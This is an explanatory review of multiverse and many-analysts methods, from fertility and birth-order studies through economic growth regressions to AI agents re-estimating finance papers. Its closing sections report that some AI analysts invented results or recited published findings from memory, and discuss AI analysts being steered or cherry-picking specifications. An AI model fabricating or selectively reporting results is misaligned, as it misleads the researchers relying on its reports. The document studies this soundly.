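Multiverse analysis got its name from a 2016 paper that used it to criticise a published finding. Psychologists have since used it to defend their own conclusions, debate a disputed one, and compare one team's choices with those of dozens of others. It has worked best when the analysts agreed on what they were estimating.

### Fertility and religion

Durante and her colleagues surveyed 275 women in their first study and 502 in their second. Single women reported less religious belief when they were fertile than when they were not, while women in relationships reported more. The researchers tested whether the difference between fertile and non-fertile women depended on relationship status, which statisticians call an interaction. In the second study they found similar interactions for social attitudes and voting.

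The 2016 researchers prepared the data in every consistent way on their list (120 for the first study, 210 for the second) and repeated the original test on each version.

| Outcome | Published p-value | Data sets with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, Study 2 | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Social attitudes, Study 2 | 0.001 | 49% |
| Preferring Obama or Romney, Study 2 | 0.004 | 46% |
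| Donating to Obama or Romney, Study 2 | 0.002 | 57% |
| Economic attitudes, Study 2 | Not significant | 8% |

In Study 1, only seven of the 120 analyses gave a significant result, and the published analysis was one of them. If there were no real effect, about six would be significant on average. The p-values were also spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as they typically are when there is no effect.

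The religiosity result in Study 2 depended mainly on how the analysis classified relationship status and defined fertile days. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which covers anything from a few dates to a long relationship. Durante and her colleagues counted these women as single. With that classification and their definition of fertile days, 13 of the 14 combinations of the other analysis choices gave a significant result. When these women were counted as being in a relationship, only 3 of the 14 did.

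The definition of fertile days mattered too. Durante and her colleagues compared days 7 to 14 of the cycle with days 17 to 25. When the 2016 researchers compared days 9 to 17 with all the other days up to day 28, the result was rarely significant, however they classified relationships. This wider definition keeps more of the 502 women than the published analysis, which used only about 300, so a smaller sample does not explain the difference. The wider definition could still be worse, because if it counts some fertile women as infertile, it will make a real effect harder to detect.

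The 2016 researchers concluded that the Study 1 finding was too fragile to take seriously. They reserved judgement on most of the others because the results depended on which analysis options were right, and nobody knew. They blamed this on gaps in theory and measurement, which preregistration would not have filled. A more precise theory of fertility would rule out some of the five definitions of fertile days, and a hormone test can detect the surge that comes just before ovulation. Durante had used such tests in other studies. A clearer question about relationships would remove one analysis choice, cutting the number of data sets from 120 to 40 in one study and from 210 to 70 in the other.

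Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom worked on the 2016 paper, call this kind of analysis a post-mortem. They add that a better study of fertility and religious belief might not need a multiverse analysis.

*Multiverse analyses in the classroom* (Heyman and Vanpaemel, 2022) describes a 2017 reanalysis by Credé and Phillips of the "power pose" study, which had claimed that holding a dominant posture changes people's hormone levels. The original analysis gave a significant effect, but most of the alternatives that Credé and Phillips ran did not.

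### Birth order and personality

Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle (2017) used a specification curve to persuade readers of their conclusion about birth order and personality. Large studies had already found that first-born and later-born children hardly differ on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Differences might still have existed in narrower traits, so the researchers tested several, including willingness to take risks and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them).

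Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle (2017) used specification curve analysis to test whether birth order affects personality traits. They had data on roughly 6,500 to 10,500 people for comparisons between families, and on 900 to 1,200 for comparisons between siblings. The choices they varied included whether to control for age and whether to exclude siblings born too close together or too far apart. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference by birth order.

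The non-significant results are unlikely to be due to too little data. With 6,500 people split evenly between first-borns and later-borns, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in everyday life. The analysis also confirmed earlier reports that first-borns rate their own intellect slightly higher, so the method could detect a birth-order effect when there was one. The sibling comparisons are less conclusive because they involve far fewer people.

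The curves also showed which specifications a researcher could pick to support almost any claim about birth order, a practice that critics of this literature had long suspected. Rohrer and her co-authors had originally planned a few main analyses with many robustness checks, but switched when she learned about specification curves. Rohrer and colleagues now think that a sensible main analysis, with the multiverse in a supplement, may work as well.

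This use of the method depends on the results being fairly uniform and on readers accepting the list of specifications. The birth-order study's results were fairly uniform, and its analytic choices mostly concerned technical matters on which researchers have little reason to disagree.

### Teenagers and screens

Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curve analysis to study digital technology and the well-being of teenagers. They had three large surveys from the United States and Britain, with 355,358 participants in all. The surveys asked about many technologies and many aspects of well-being, so there were more than 600 million possible specifications for the British survey alone. They found a negative association, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which they concluded was too small to justify a change in policy.

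Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) ran their own specification curves on the same surveys and found a substantial negative association between social media use and the mental health of girls. The median standardised estimates ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, depending on the survey. An estimate of −0.24 means that girls who used social media one standard deviation more than average scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on mental health. When there are no control variables, squaring the estimate gives the share of variation in mental health that social media use explains, which is about 1% to 6% here. By the same rule, Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% corresponds to an association of about −0.06.

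The two teams differed mainly in what they pooled. Orben and Przybylski's headline result covered every technology in the surveys, including television, and combined girls with boys. Twenge and colleagues looked at social media separately and at girls separately. They also objected to controlling for variables that technology use might affect. If heavy use damages a girl's relationship with her parents, for example, controlling for that relationship removes part of the effect, as controlling for speed does in the traffic example.

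An invented example shows how both conclusions can come from one data set. Suppose a survey covers five technologies, and the association with well-being is −0.20 for girls' use of social media, −0.08 for boys' use of social media and −0.02 for each of the other eight combinations of technology and gender. The median of the ten is −0.02 and the mean is −0.044, so an analyst who summarises all ten will report a tiny association. An analyst who looks only at girls' use of social media will report one ten times the median. Both analysts are correct, because they are estimating different quantities.

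More specifications could not have settled this dispute, because the teams were estimating different quantities. Each question needs its own curve, so the pooled analysis was a poor basis for judging any particular technology or group. The narrower analysis has a weakness too, because Twenge and colleagues chose their subgroup after the first team had published results from the same surveys. Readers cannot tell from these data alone how far those results guided the choice, so new data would provide a better test.

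Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, agree that the pooled curve hid real differences. They also argue that using a specification curve to test for an effect can produce serious biases and false positives, because a specification that omits an important control variable counts as much as one that includes it. Their alternative, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by how well the data support it and lets the association differ between groups. With it, they found that the association depends on the device, on gender, and on whether the teenagers or their parents rated the teenagers' well-being.

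When teenagers and parents give different answers, neither specification curve can show whose rating better captures well-being, so researchers have to decide. Model averaging also requires causal judgement, because a method that rewards fit may give a collider a high weight.

*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) repeats the criticism that a specification curve led Orben and Przybylski to conclude wrongly that the association between adolescents' technology use and well-being was practically negligible. The criticism is fair if Orben and Przybylski meant every technology and every group, but the average association in their data was small. None of these analyses can show whether social media harms girls, because unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time on it.

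### Many analysts, one data set

Each list of specifications so far came from a single team. A many-analysts study shows which analyses other researchers would have chosen. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked them whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

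Twenty teams (69%) found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards. The other nine found no significant difference, and two of these estimated slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players. Across all the teams, the estimated odds for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. A single team would be unlikely to think of all of them, so a many-analysts study is a useful check on one team's list. It also shows how often researchers choose each option, which a multiverse analysis doesn't. Those frequencies are needed to calculate how likely an extreme result is to have been cherry-picked, although 29 teams give only a rough estimate of them. The teams also knew they were being compared and had little reason to prefer one answer, so they may have behaved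 better than researchers who need a publishable result.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data and argued that the results diverged mainly because the question was unclear. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean whether such players get more red cards overall, for whatever reason, or whether a referee treats two players differently when only their skin colour differs. If dark-skinned players play in defence more often and defenders get more red cards, an analyst should control for position to answer the second question but not the first.

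When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise estimand and used causal reasoning to choose the controls, the results varied only within a narrow range. This weakens the popular conclusion that social scientists can get any answer they like from the same data. The original exercise was still useful because it showed that twenty-nine teams read the same one-sentence question in different ways, which someone who had seen only one of their papers would not have known. Rohrer and colleagues similarly argue that if a many-analysts study aims to document how researchers approach a data set, their different readings of the question are a finding.

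In 2022, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues ran a larger study in sociology. They gave 73 teams the same surveys from many countries and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies, the same question the AI analysts worked on in the m-value study. About 25% of the teams' estimates showed significantly lower support, 17% showed significantly higher support, and 58% were not significant.

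Breznau and his colleagues then coded every analytic decision they could identify in each team's work. These decisions, together with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates, so a list of separate choices was a poor guide to the result. The rest of the variation was not random, because two teams that make identical choices with identical data will get identical estimates unless one of them makes a mistake. The choices may matter mostly in combination, or the coders may have missed some of them.

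A multiverse analysis can detect such combinations because it runs them all, whereas 73 teams try only some of them. It would therefore be sensible to do both, with the teams finding the options and a computer combining them. The question may have been unclear here too, since "more immigration" can mean a larger foreign-born population or a faster rate of arrival.

Organisers of many-analysts studies may pick topics on which researchers already disagree, which would make typical findings look more fragile than they are. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reduces this problem by using a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite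 effect.

Reversals were therefore rare, but a different analyst would often have reported no clear effect. If each reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree for only 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The true share is probably higher because some claims are more secure than others. The 24% doesn't measure cherry-picking, because some reanalysts may have used less powerful methods and an honest original team could have reported any defensible analysis.

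### How common the method is and how well researchers report it

In 2022 Heyman and Vanpaemel wrote that systematically exploring alternative analyses was rather uncommon in psychology, and that studies of whether particular findings were robust were largely lacking. They proposed that students do some of this work, and Heyman supervised eight undergraduates who each wrote a thesis on a multiverse analysis of an existing data set.

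Their advice on choosing a study shows why the method spread slowly. The original researchers have to share their data in a raw enough form. If they release only a column that marks women as fertile or not, nobody can try other definitions of fertile days. The published result should also be reproducible, or an analyst can't be sure that she has understood the data. Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) examined 35 articles with reusable data from the journal *Cognition* and could reproduce the key results of only 11 without the original authors' help. They could not reproduce those of 13 others even with that help. The researchers who reanalysed the fertility studies had to correct minor errors before they could start.

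The method has become more common since then. Short and colleagues describe growing adoption across disciplines. *TOP 2025*, an update to guidelines on openness in research, lists multiverse and many-analysts studies among the designs that can verify a result, whereas the previous edition listed only replication. This evidence does not show what share of psychology papers include such an analysis.

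Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, cite a systematic review by Nepomuceno and colleagues in which only 72.4% of the articles contained a plot of the results. Most authors summarise the results with a median and the share of specifications that are significant, which leaves out the choices behind each estimate. Linde and colleagues argue that the usual plots don't solve this when there are many specifications, and propose plotting a decision tree of only the choices that change the estimate most.

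Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, thinks the problem goes beyond plots. He argues that the method suits researchers who want to avoid responsibility for a conclusion, since they can publish hundreds of results and let the reader decide. He also argues that it suits people who want to discredit a finding, because they can add weak specifications until the results look chaotic. He reviewed multiverse analyses published in 2025, and Linde and colleagues report that in about a quarter of them the individual specifications mattered little to the researchers. Modrák considers this only tentative support for his first worry. For the second he offers anecdotes, such as the use of multiverse analysis to cast doubt on precautions against Covid-19.

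He proposes that readers judge a multiverse analysis by its worst specification and treat a large number of specifications as a weakness. The first rule would discourage padding, because one indefensible analysis would count against the whole set. It is also severe, and the fertility reanalysis might well fail it because every specification split women into two groups by cycle day. The researchers knew that statisticians criticise this practice, but they followed Durante's method because they were examining her result.

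## How economists have used these methods

Economists complained about selective reporting of regressions decades before psychologists ran multiverse analyses. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described researchers who fit perhaps thousands of statistical models and report the one or several they like. As a result, he wrote, "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously".

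Leamer split the variance of an estimate into two parts, S + M. S is the ordinary sampling variance, which shrinks as the data grow. M reflects the chance that the model is wrong, and stays the same no matter how much data researchers collect. He compared this to a room full of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but the rulers would be as crude as before. In the city's case, records from a million more drivers would reduce S but would not show whether higher petrol prices caused the fall in accidents. The data contain no information about the size of M, so researchers have to judge it.

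### Extreme bounds analysis

Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it. In his test for fragility, extreme bounds analysis, the researcher divides the explanatory variables into important ones, which stay in every model, and doubtful ones, which she may leave out or combine in any weighted sum. She then finds the smallest and largest estimates that any treatment of the doubtful variables can produce. The conclusion is robust if both estimates have the same sign and fragile if their signs differ.

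Leamer examined whether capital punishment deters murder, using murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all the variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then invented five researchers with different opinions about which variables matter.

| Researcher | Variables in every model | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
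| Right winger | Punishment | −22.6 to −0.9 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.9 to −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.7 to +1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.6 to +12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.3 to +4.1 |

The first two researchers would report that executions deter murder whichever model they used, but the other three could find that executions cause murders. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data was "too fragile to be believed". He had also set aside the problem that states may have adopted the death penalty because they had many murders.

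In *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, McAleer and Pagan showed that the bounds depend only on a standard statistic for testing whether variables can be dropped from a regression (the F-statistic), and so add nothing to traditional methods. They also argued that extreme bounds analysis is arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting. Leamer's table partly supports this argument, since a researcher can make deterrence look robust by declaring the right variables important. But Leamer printed all five rows, so readers could see how much the result depended on that choice.

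### Millions of growth regressions

In 1992 Levine and Renelt applied extreme bounds analysis to economic growth. Economists had linked dozens of variables to growth, and each link was significant in at least one published regression. For each variable, Levine and Renelt ran regressions that included a few fixed variables and up to three others from a pool. They took the lowest value of the estimate minus two standard errors and the highest value of the estimate plus two standard errors. They judged a variable not robust if the first was negative and the second positive, which was the case for almost all of the variables.

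Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, argued that the test was too strict. A variable fails if even one regression among thousands gives an insignificant estimate or one with the wrong sign, and anyone who runs enough regressions will probably find one. Many growth variables also measure similar things, which makes the estimates unstable when they appear together. Under this rule, the single +1.2% among the city's twelve results would be enough to reject the finding of a fall, even though ten of the results show one.

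Xavier Sala-i-Martin's working paper, which became *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* in the *American Economic Review* later in 1997, tested 59 variables for a link with economic growth. Every regression included income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960, the variable he was testing, and three of the other 58. There are 30,856 ways to choose three from 58, so testing all 59 took about 1.8 million regressions. He then ran a second round with the investment rate in every regression.

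In the first round, 58 of the 59 variables failed the extreme bounds test. The exception was the share of the population that is Confucian, which is zero in most countries and mainly distinguishes the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Investment in equipment failed even though it was significant in 99.97% of its regressions, and so did growth in the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports), which was significant in only 0.05%.

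Sala-i-Martin replaced this label with a degree of confidence. Suppose regression j gives the estimate bⱼ with the standard error sⱼ. If the uncertainty about the true coefficient follows a normal distribution around bⱼ, the share of that distribution above zero is Φ(bⱼ / sⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He averaged these shares over all the regressions for a variable,

A = Σ wⱼ Φ(bⱼ / sⱼ)

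with weights wⱼ that add up to one and are larger for models that fit the data better. He took the larger of A and 1 − A, and considered a variable strongly related to growth if the result was above 0.95. By this rule, 21 of the 59 variables passed. They included the rule of law and the number of years a country's economy had been open to trade. Government spending and inflation did not pass.

In Sala-i-Martin's table, six of the 21 variables reach 0.95 only because of the weights, although he counts four in the text. One is the number of revolutions and coups, which was significant in only 2.8% of its regressions but scored 0.995 because a few well-fitting models carried almost all the weight. With equal weights it scored 0.696. He warned that a model can fit too well if it includes variables that growth itself affects, the same problem as with the insurer's discount.

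The choice of controls was also a problem. Once he held investment constant, revolutions and wars were no longer significantly associated with growth. He took this to mean that they harm growth by discouraging investment. If so, the rounds with and without investment answer different questions, as the models with and without driving speed do in the traffic example. Pooling them would have repeated the problem that critics found in Ganslmeier and Vlandas's regressions.

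Other economists produced different lists of variables from similar data. In 2004 Sala-i-Martin and two co-authors used a new method to average estimates across models and found 18 robust variables out of 67, according to the abstract on the University of Cambridge's *Bayesian Model Averaging* page. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, replied that economists need only one regression, which starts with all the candidate variables and uses an automatic procedure to drop the unnecessary ones. They did this within 15 minutes of receiving the data. Their approach avoids weighting thousands of poor models, but an automatic procedure can't determine whether a variable is a cause of growth or a result of it.

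Sturm and Haan (2005) reanalyzed Sala-i-Martin's data with an estimator that is less sensitive to outliers, and found that this changed which variables were significant. Extreme bounds analysis would normally miss this, because it varies only the control variables. The specification curves of Simonsohn and colleagues vary every analytic choice, including the estimator, the sample and the way of measuring the outcome. The sociologists Young and Holsteen took a similar step in 2017 with multimodel analysis, which shows the spread of estimates across many models and how much each part of the model contributes to that spread.

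### Nonstandard errors

In a many-analysts study in finance published in 2024, Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 research teams the same trading data and six hypotheses about how well a market works. The project took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the teams' estimates varied about as much as a single estimate would vary from sampling error. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation between analysts using the same data the nonstandard error. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same analyst had drawn different data.

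Suppose an estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1, which gives p = 0.05. If the nonstandard error (the variation in estimates across research teams) is also 1 and the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and p rises to 0.16. A reader who sees only one team's paper would be too confident in its result.

This calculation assumes that all the teams are estimating the same quantity. Economists have more than one accepted measure of market efficiency, for example, so some of the spread may reflect different interpretations of the question, as in the football study. A nonstandard error can also be too small, because it measures only the part of Leamer's M on which researchers visibly disagree and leaves out any mistake that all the teams share.

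### Re-estimating 324 papers with AI agents

Angrist and Pischke responded to Leamer in 2010. According to *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, they agreed with his diagnosis but not necessarily with his prescription. They favored better research designs, such as natural experiments, in which a law or other event affects some firms but not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so the unaffected firms can serve as a comparison.

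Researchers who use a natural experiment still have to make many analysis choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, studied 324 finance and accounting papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. One is the Regulation SHO pilot of 2005–2007, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed the rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for a random subset of stocks. Researchers have used it to study short selling, how short selling affects share prices, how share prices affect corporate investment, and further effects in that chain.

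The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. For each paper, they reproduced the main estimate and listed the forks behind it. The median paper had 26 forks with 215 options. A second agent rejected options that failed Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions and chose the four to eight forks it expected to matter most. Each paper's grid contained every combination of the remaining options at these forks, with a median of 192 specifications. The agents fixed each grid and the method of calculating p-values before they estimated any alternative. They ran 62,409 specifications in all, and other agents checked their work.

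Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced the main estimate for 128 of the 305 that had published a significance test (42%). To count as reproduced, an estimate needed the published sign and p ≤ 0.10, and its size generally had to be within 25% of the published one. On average, 68% of the specifications in a grid kept the published sign, but only 25% also had p < 0.10. No specification met both conditions for 23% of the claims, while every specification did for 12 claims.

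If a researcher tested an effect that did not exist, about 5% of specifications on average would have the predicted sign and p < 0.10. The 16 papers that reported no effect provide a rough check, with an average of 7%. The 25% for directional claims is well above both, so the literature as a whole isn't noise. The 68% is weaker support than it sounds, because chance alone would give 50%. Even a false claim should do better than that, since the alternative specifications reuse much of the data that produced the published sign.

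For 50 of the 306 directional claims (16%), the result depended on a single fork. The claim held in at least 50% of the specifications with one option at that fork, but in 10% or fewer with another. One of these claims came from a paper on a law that states adopted in different years. The agents used three modern methods for comparing states that had adopted the law with states that had not. The claim held in 100% of the specifications with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third.

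Gao and Xiao also measured how much each fork matters. For each option at a fork, they calculated the share of specifications in which the claim held, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Some difference would appear by chance, so they repeated the calculation after shuffling the option labels. The table shows seven of their thirteen types of fork.

| Fork | Papers that varied it | Average difference (points) | With shuffled labels |
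|---|---|---|---|
| Settings specific to a research design, such as how close to a cut-off to look | 46 | 21 | 6 |
| Estimator | 104 | 18 | 4 |
| Definition of the outcome | 213 | 17 | 4 |
| Time period | 191 | 13 | 4 |
| Control variables | 199 | 11 | 3 |
| Construction of the sample | 157 | 10 | 3 |
| Outliers | 100 | 7 | 2 |

Control variables, which were the whole subject of the growth regressions, mattered less here than the estimator, the outcome or the time period.

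### What the 25% measures

The agents had the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. For the rest, they rebuilt the data sets, mostly from newer versions of the databases the authors had used, and for 77 papers they had to substitute a different source for at least one input. When they failed to reproduce an estimate and both sample sizes were known, their sample size differed from the published one by more than 1% in 87% of cases. They reproduced 15 of the 18 directional claims for which they had the authors' files, but only 39% of the others. So some of the failures probably come from the rebuilt data rather than the original research.

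This also affects the 25%. The claims that the agents could not reproduce kept their sign and significance in only 14% of specifications, but many of those grids start from an estimate that doesn't match the paper. The average for reproduced claims was 41%, which is a better measure of how far published results depend on analytic choices. It may overstate how robust the literature is as a whole, because a claim that only just reached significance is less likely to be reproduced.

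In their companion paper, Gao and Xiao used a similar procedure on ten studies from a management journal that had published the data and code. The agents reproduced all ten original estimates. But the share of valid specifications that kept the original sign and had p < 0.05 ranged from 0% to 78% across the studies. It was above half in only two of them, even using the higher figure where a study had two. Ten studies is a small sample, but the results suggest that better data would not remove most of the fragility.

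After the final checks, 108 serious problems remained in the agents' work on 69 of the 324 papers, and 14 of these problems could change the estimates. Gao and Xiao ran the procedure only once per paper, so they don't know how much the grids would vary between runs. Their results also depend on an agent's judgement of which analyses are valid. In 259 papers, that agent excluded at least one of the paper's own options, either as invalid or by fixing the fork at another option. When Gao and Xiao put these options back, the average share of specifications that kept the claim rose only from 23% to 26%, so these exclusions don't explain why the share is low.

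A low share does not mean that a claim is false. In 43% of the specifications for directional claims, the estimate kept its sign but lost its significance. This can happen even when the effect is real, if an option measures the outcome badly or discards much of the sample. The agents also often calculated p-values more cautiously than the authors had, for example when only a few states had adopted a law. The 32% with the opposite sign are harder to reconcile with a real effect, but some of these estimates may be very close to zero.

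Better research design made less difference than Angrist and Pischke might have hoped, though the evidence is limited. Claims that used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, held in a share of specifications 25 percentage points higher than claims that compared changes in affected and unaffected groups. But only eight claims used a regression discontinuity, all from one natural experiment, and within that experiment the difference wasn't significant. Claims based on the randomised Regulation SHO pilot held in 21% of specifications, slightly below average. Random assignment prevents confounding, but researchers still have to choose how to measure an outcome far removed from the treatment, such as corporate investment.

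### Does the decline with distance point to selection?

Gao and Xiao counted how many choices separated each specification from the paper's own. Among the reproduced claims whose original specification they could identify, 81% held under that specification. The figure was below 100% mainly because the agents calculated p-values differently from the authors. Claims held in 64% of specifications with one choice changed, 57% with two, and 47% with three or more.

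Cherry-picking would produce this pattern. If authors search for a specification that works, their neighbours' specifications will tend to do worse. But honest authors can produce it too. Suppose every study in a field looks for a real effect that gives each reasonable specification an even chance of reaching p < 0.10 with the right sign. Each researcher chooses one specification in advance, and journals publish only the significant results. All the published specifications then succeed. If the estimates are normally distributed, the chance that another specification of a published study also succeeds is

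1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. This is 86% for a correlation of 0.9, 67% for 0.5 and 50% for none. Changing more choices generally lowers the correlation, so the share falls with distance even though nobody picked an analysis for its result. Gao and Xiao's own sample works like these journals, since a claim counts as reproduced only if the authors' specification reached p ≤ 0.10 on the agents' data. Authors may also simply have chosen better specifications than the alternatives.

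Other findings in the study are also ambiguous. Claims with larger published t-statistics were more robust, as they would be under either explanation. Claims kept their sign slightly less often when more papers had already used the same natural experiment (2.4 percentage points less for every ten earlier papers), which could mean that later researchers had to search harder for a significant result. Yet claims about heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average. The papers did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the papers' claims, but a researcher can leave out a choice because she never thought of it. The decline is good evidence that published results come from the favourable end of what the data could have given, but it can't show whether this is due to authors, journals or chance.

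The robustness tables that economists usually print change one choice at a time, which can make a claim look more robust than it does across all specifications. Among the 267 claims whose own specification could be identified, including those that the agents failed to reproduce, the claim held in 36% of specifications with one change and in 30% of all specifications.

### Human teams with the authors' files

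Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature*, had human teams check the reproducibility and robustness of a large set of studies in economics and political science. The teams started with the original data and code, so a failure is stronger evidence about the original analysis than a failure on rebuilt data would be. Gao and Xiao cite an average of 13 active days to reproduce an article and check its robustness. At that rate, 324 papers would take one person about 16 years of working days. Gao and Xiao estimate that each of their own ten management studies took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

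Even when Pérignon and colleagues (2024) reran the original code of 168 research teams on the same raw data, they regenerated the exact results only 52% of the time. The agents had to meet a looser standard, but the comparison still makes their 42% on mostly rebuilt data look less damning.

Human reanalysts have also upheld published claims more often than the agents' grids did. In the random sample of 100 social and behavioural studies, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, whereas 25% of the specifications here kept a claim. The figures aren't directly comparable, because each human reanalyst drew a conclusion from the analysis she thought best, while a grid counts every combination equally, including many that no researcher would choose as her main analysis. The fields and the data differ too. Human reanalyses are better for judging whether another competent researcher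 would have agreed, and grids for judging how much room the authors had to choose.

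## Do AI analysts cherry-pick?

The agents that re-estimated the 324 finance papers ran grids of specifications they had fixed beforehand. An AI analyst is an AI agent that takes data and a question, runs the analysis and reports a conclusion. Most people who use one give it far more freedom than that. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents.

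Suppose the mayor gives the city's accident records to an AI analyst. If she runs it twice and it reports a 20% fall the first time and a 7.8% fall the second, its results vary, but it may not have selected either one. If it reports 7.8% until she mentions that she believes in the law, and then reports 20%, she has steered it. If she asks a neutral question and it tries all twelve specifications but reports only the largest fall, it has cherry-picked without being prompted. Researchers have found plenty of variation, and strong steering in some models. They know less about unprompted cherry-picking, partly because few requests are completely neutral.

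### How much the results vary

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three data sets: the football records from the red-card study, a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, and American election surveys. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and left the other choices to the agents. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every analysis, because in early trials some agents had invented their results and others had repeated the published red-card findings from memory. The auditor passed 3,303 analyses (67%).

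Estimates differed even among the approved runs. For the hypothesis that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely, they ranged from negative to positive. Auspurg and Brüderl found little variation in the football data with a fixed estimand, but they also restricted the controls, which the AI analysts chose for themselves. Fixing the estimand may therefore not be enough to make estimates agree. Bertran and colleagues also gave AI analysts the documented specification of one of the human football teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the human one, so the details missing from the team's report made little difference, at least for that specification.

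Gao and Xiao modelled a test on the finance study by Menkveld and his colleagues. They gave 150 agents (100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6) one data set, containing every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated how fast six features of the market had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, a small fraction of what the human study required. The table shows the spread of the middle half of the 150 estimates and which fork explained the most variance.

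| Feature of the market | Spread of the middle half (points a year) | Most important fork | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how hard price changes are to predict) | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized spread (what dealers keep of that gap) | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
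| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

The 95% comes from a difference between estimands. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their price, so both answers can be right if the price rose by about 11% a year (1.061 / 0.954 = 1.11). An analyst who reported only one would not be wrong, but a reader could easily take "volume rose" to mean that people traded more shares.

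Other disagreements are harder to justify. Two groups of agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. Those that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the signs found a fall of 0.6%. For volatility, the main choice of method explained only 21% of the variance in the estimates. But the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.54 points across all agents, and at most 0.12 points among agents that made the same choice. A few outliers probably account for much of the remaining variance.

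The agents explored fewer options than human teams had. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend by ordinary least squares, and none used the relative changes that 58% of the human teams had calculated. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have pushed the agents towards a trend line. Choices also differed between models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used another accepted measure, the variance ratio. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Similar answers from ten runs of one model may therefore reflect only that model's usual choices.

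A newer comparison suggests that AI analysts do not always explore less than human ones. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the immigration question that Breznau and his colleagues had given to 73 human teams. In 20 runs, Anthropic's Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) produced 1,058 estimates, while OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.5) produced 359 and a random sample of 20 human teams produced 342. Even a large number of specifications can leave out a choice that matters. Claude Code tried more kinds of model than the human teams but varied the sample less. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

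### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao also tested whether AI analysts could resolve their disagreements. Other AI agents reviewed the 150 reports in writing, and the analysts revised their work. Although 42% of the analysts changed a measure, the spread of results hardly changed. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the revisions moved an estimate closer to the median and 36% moved it further away.

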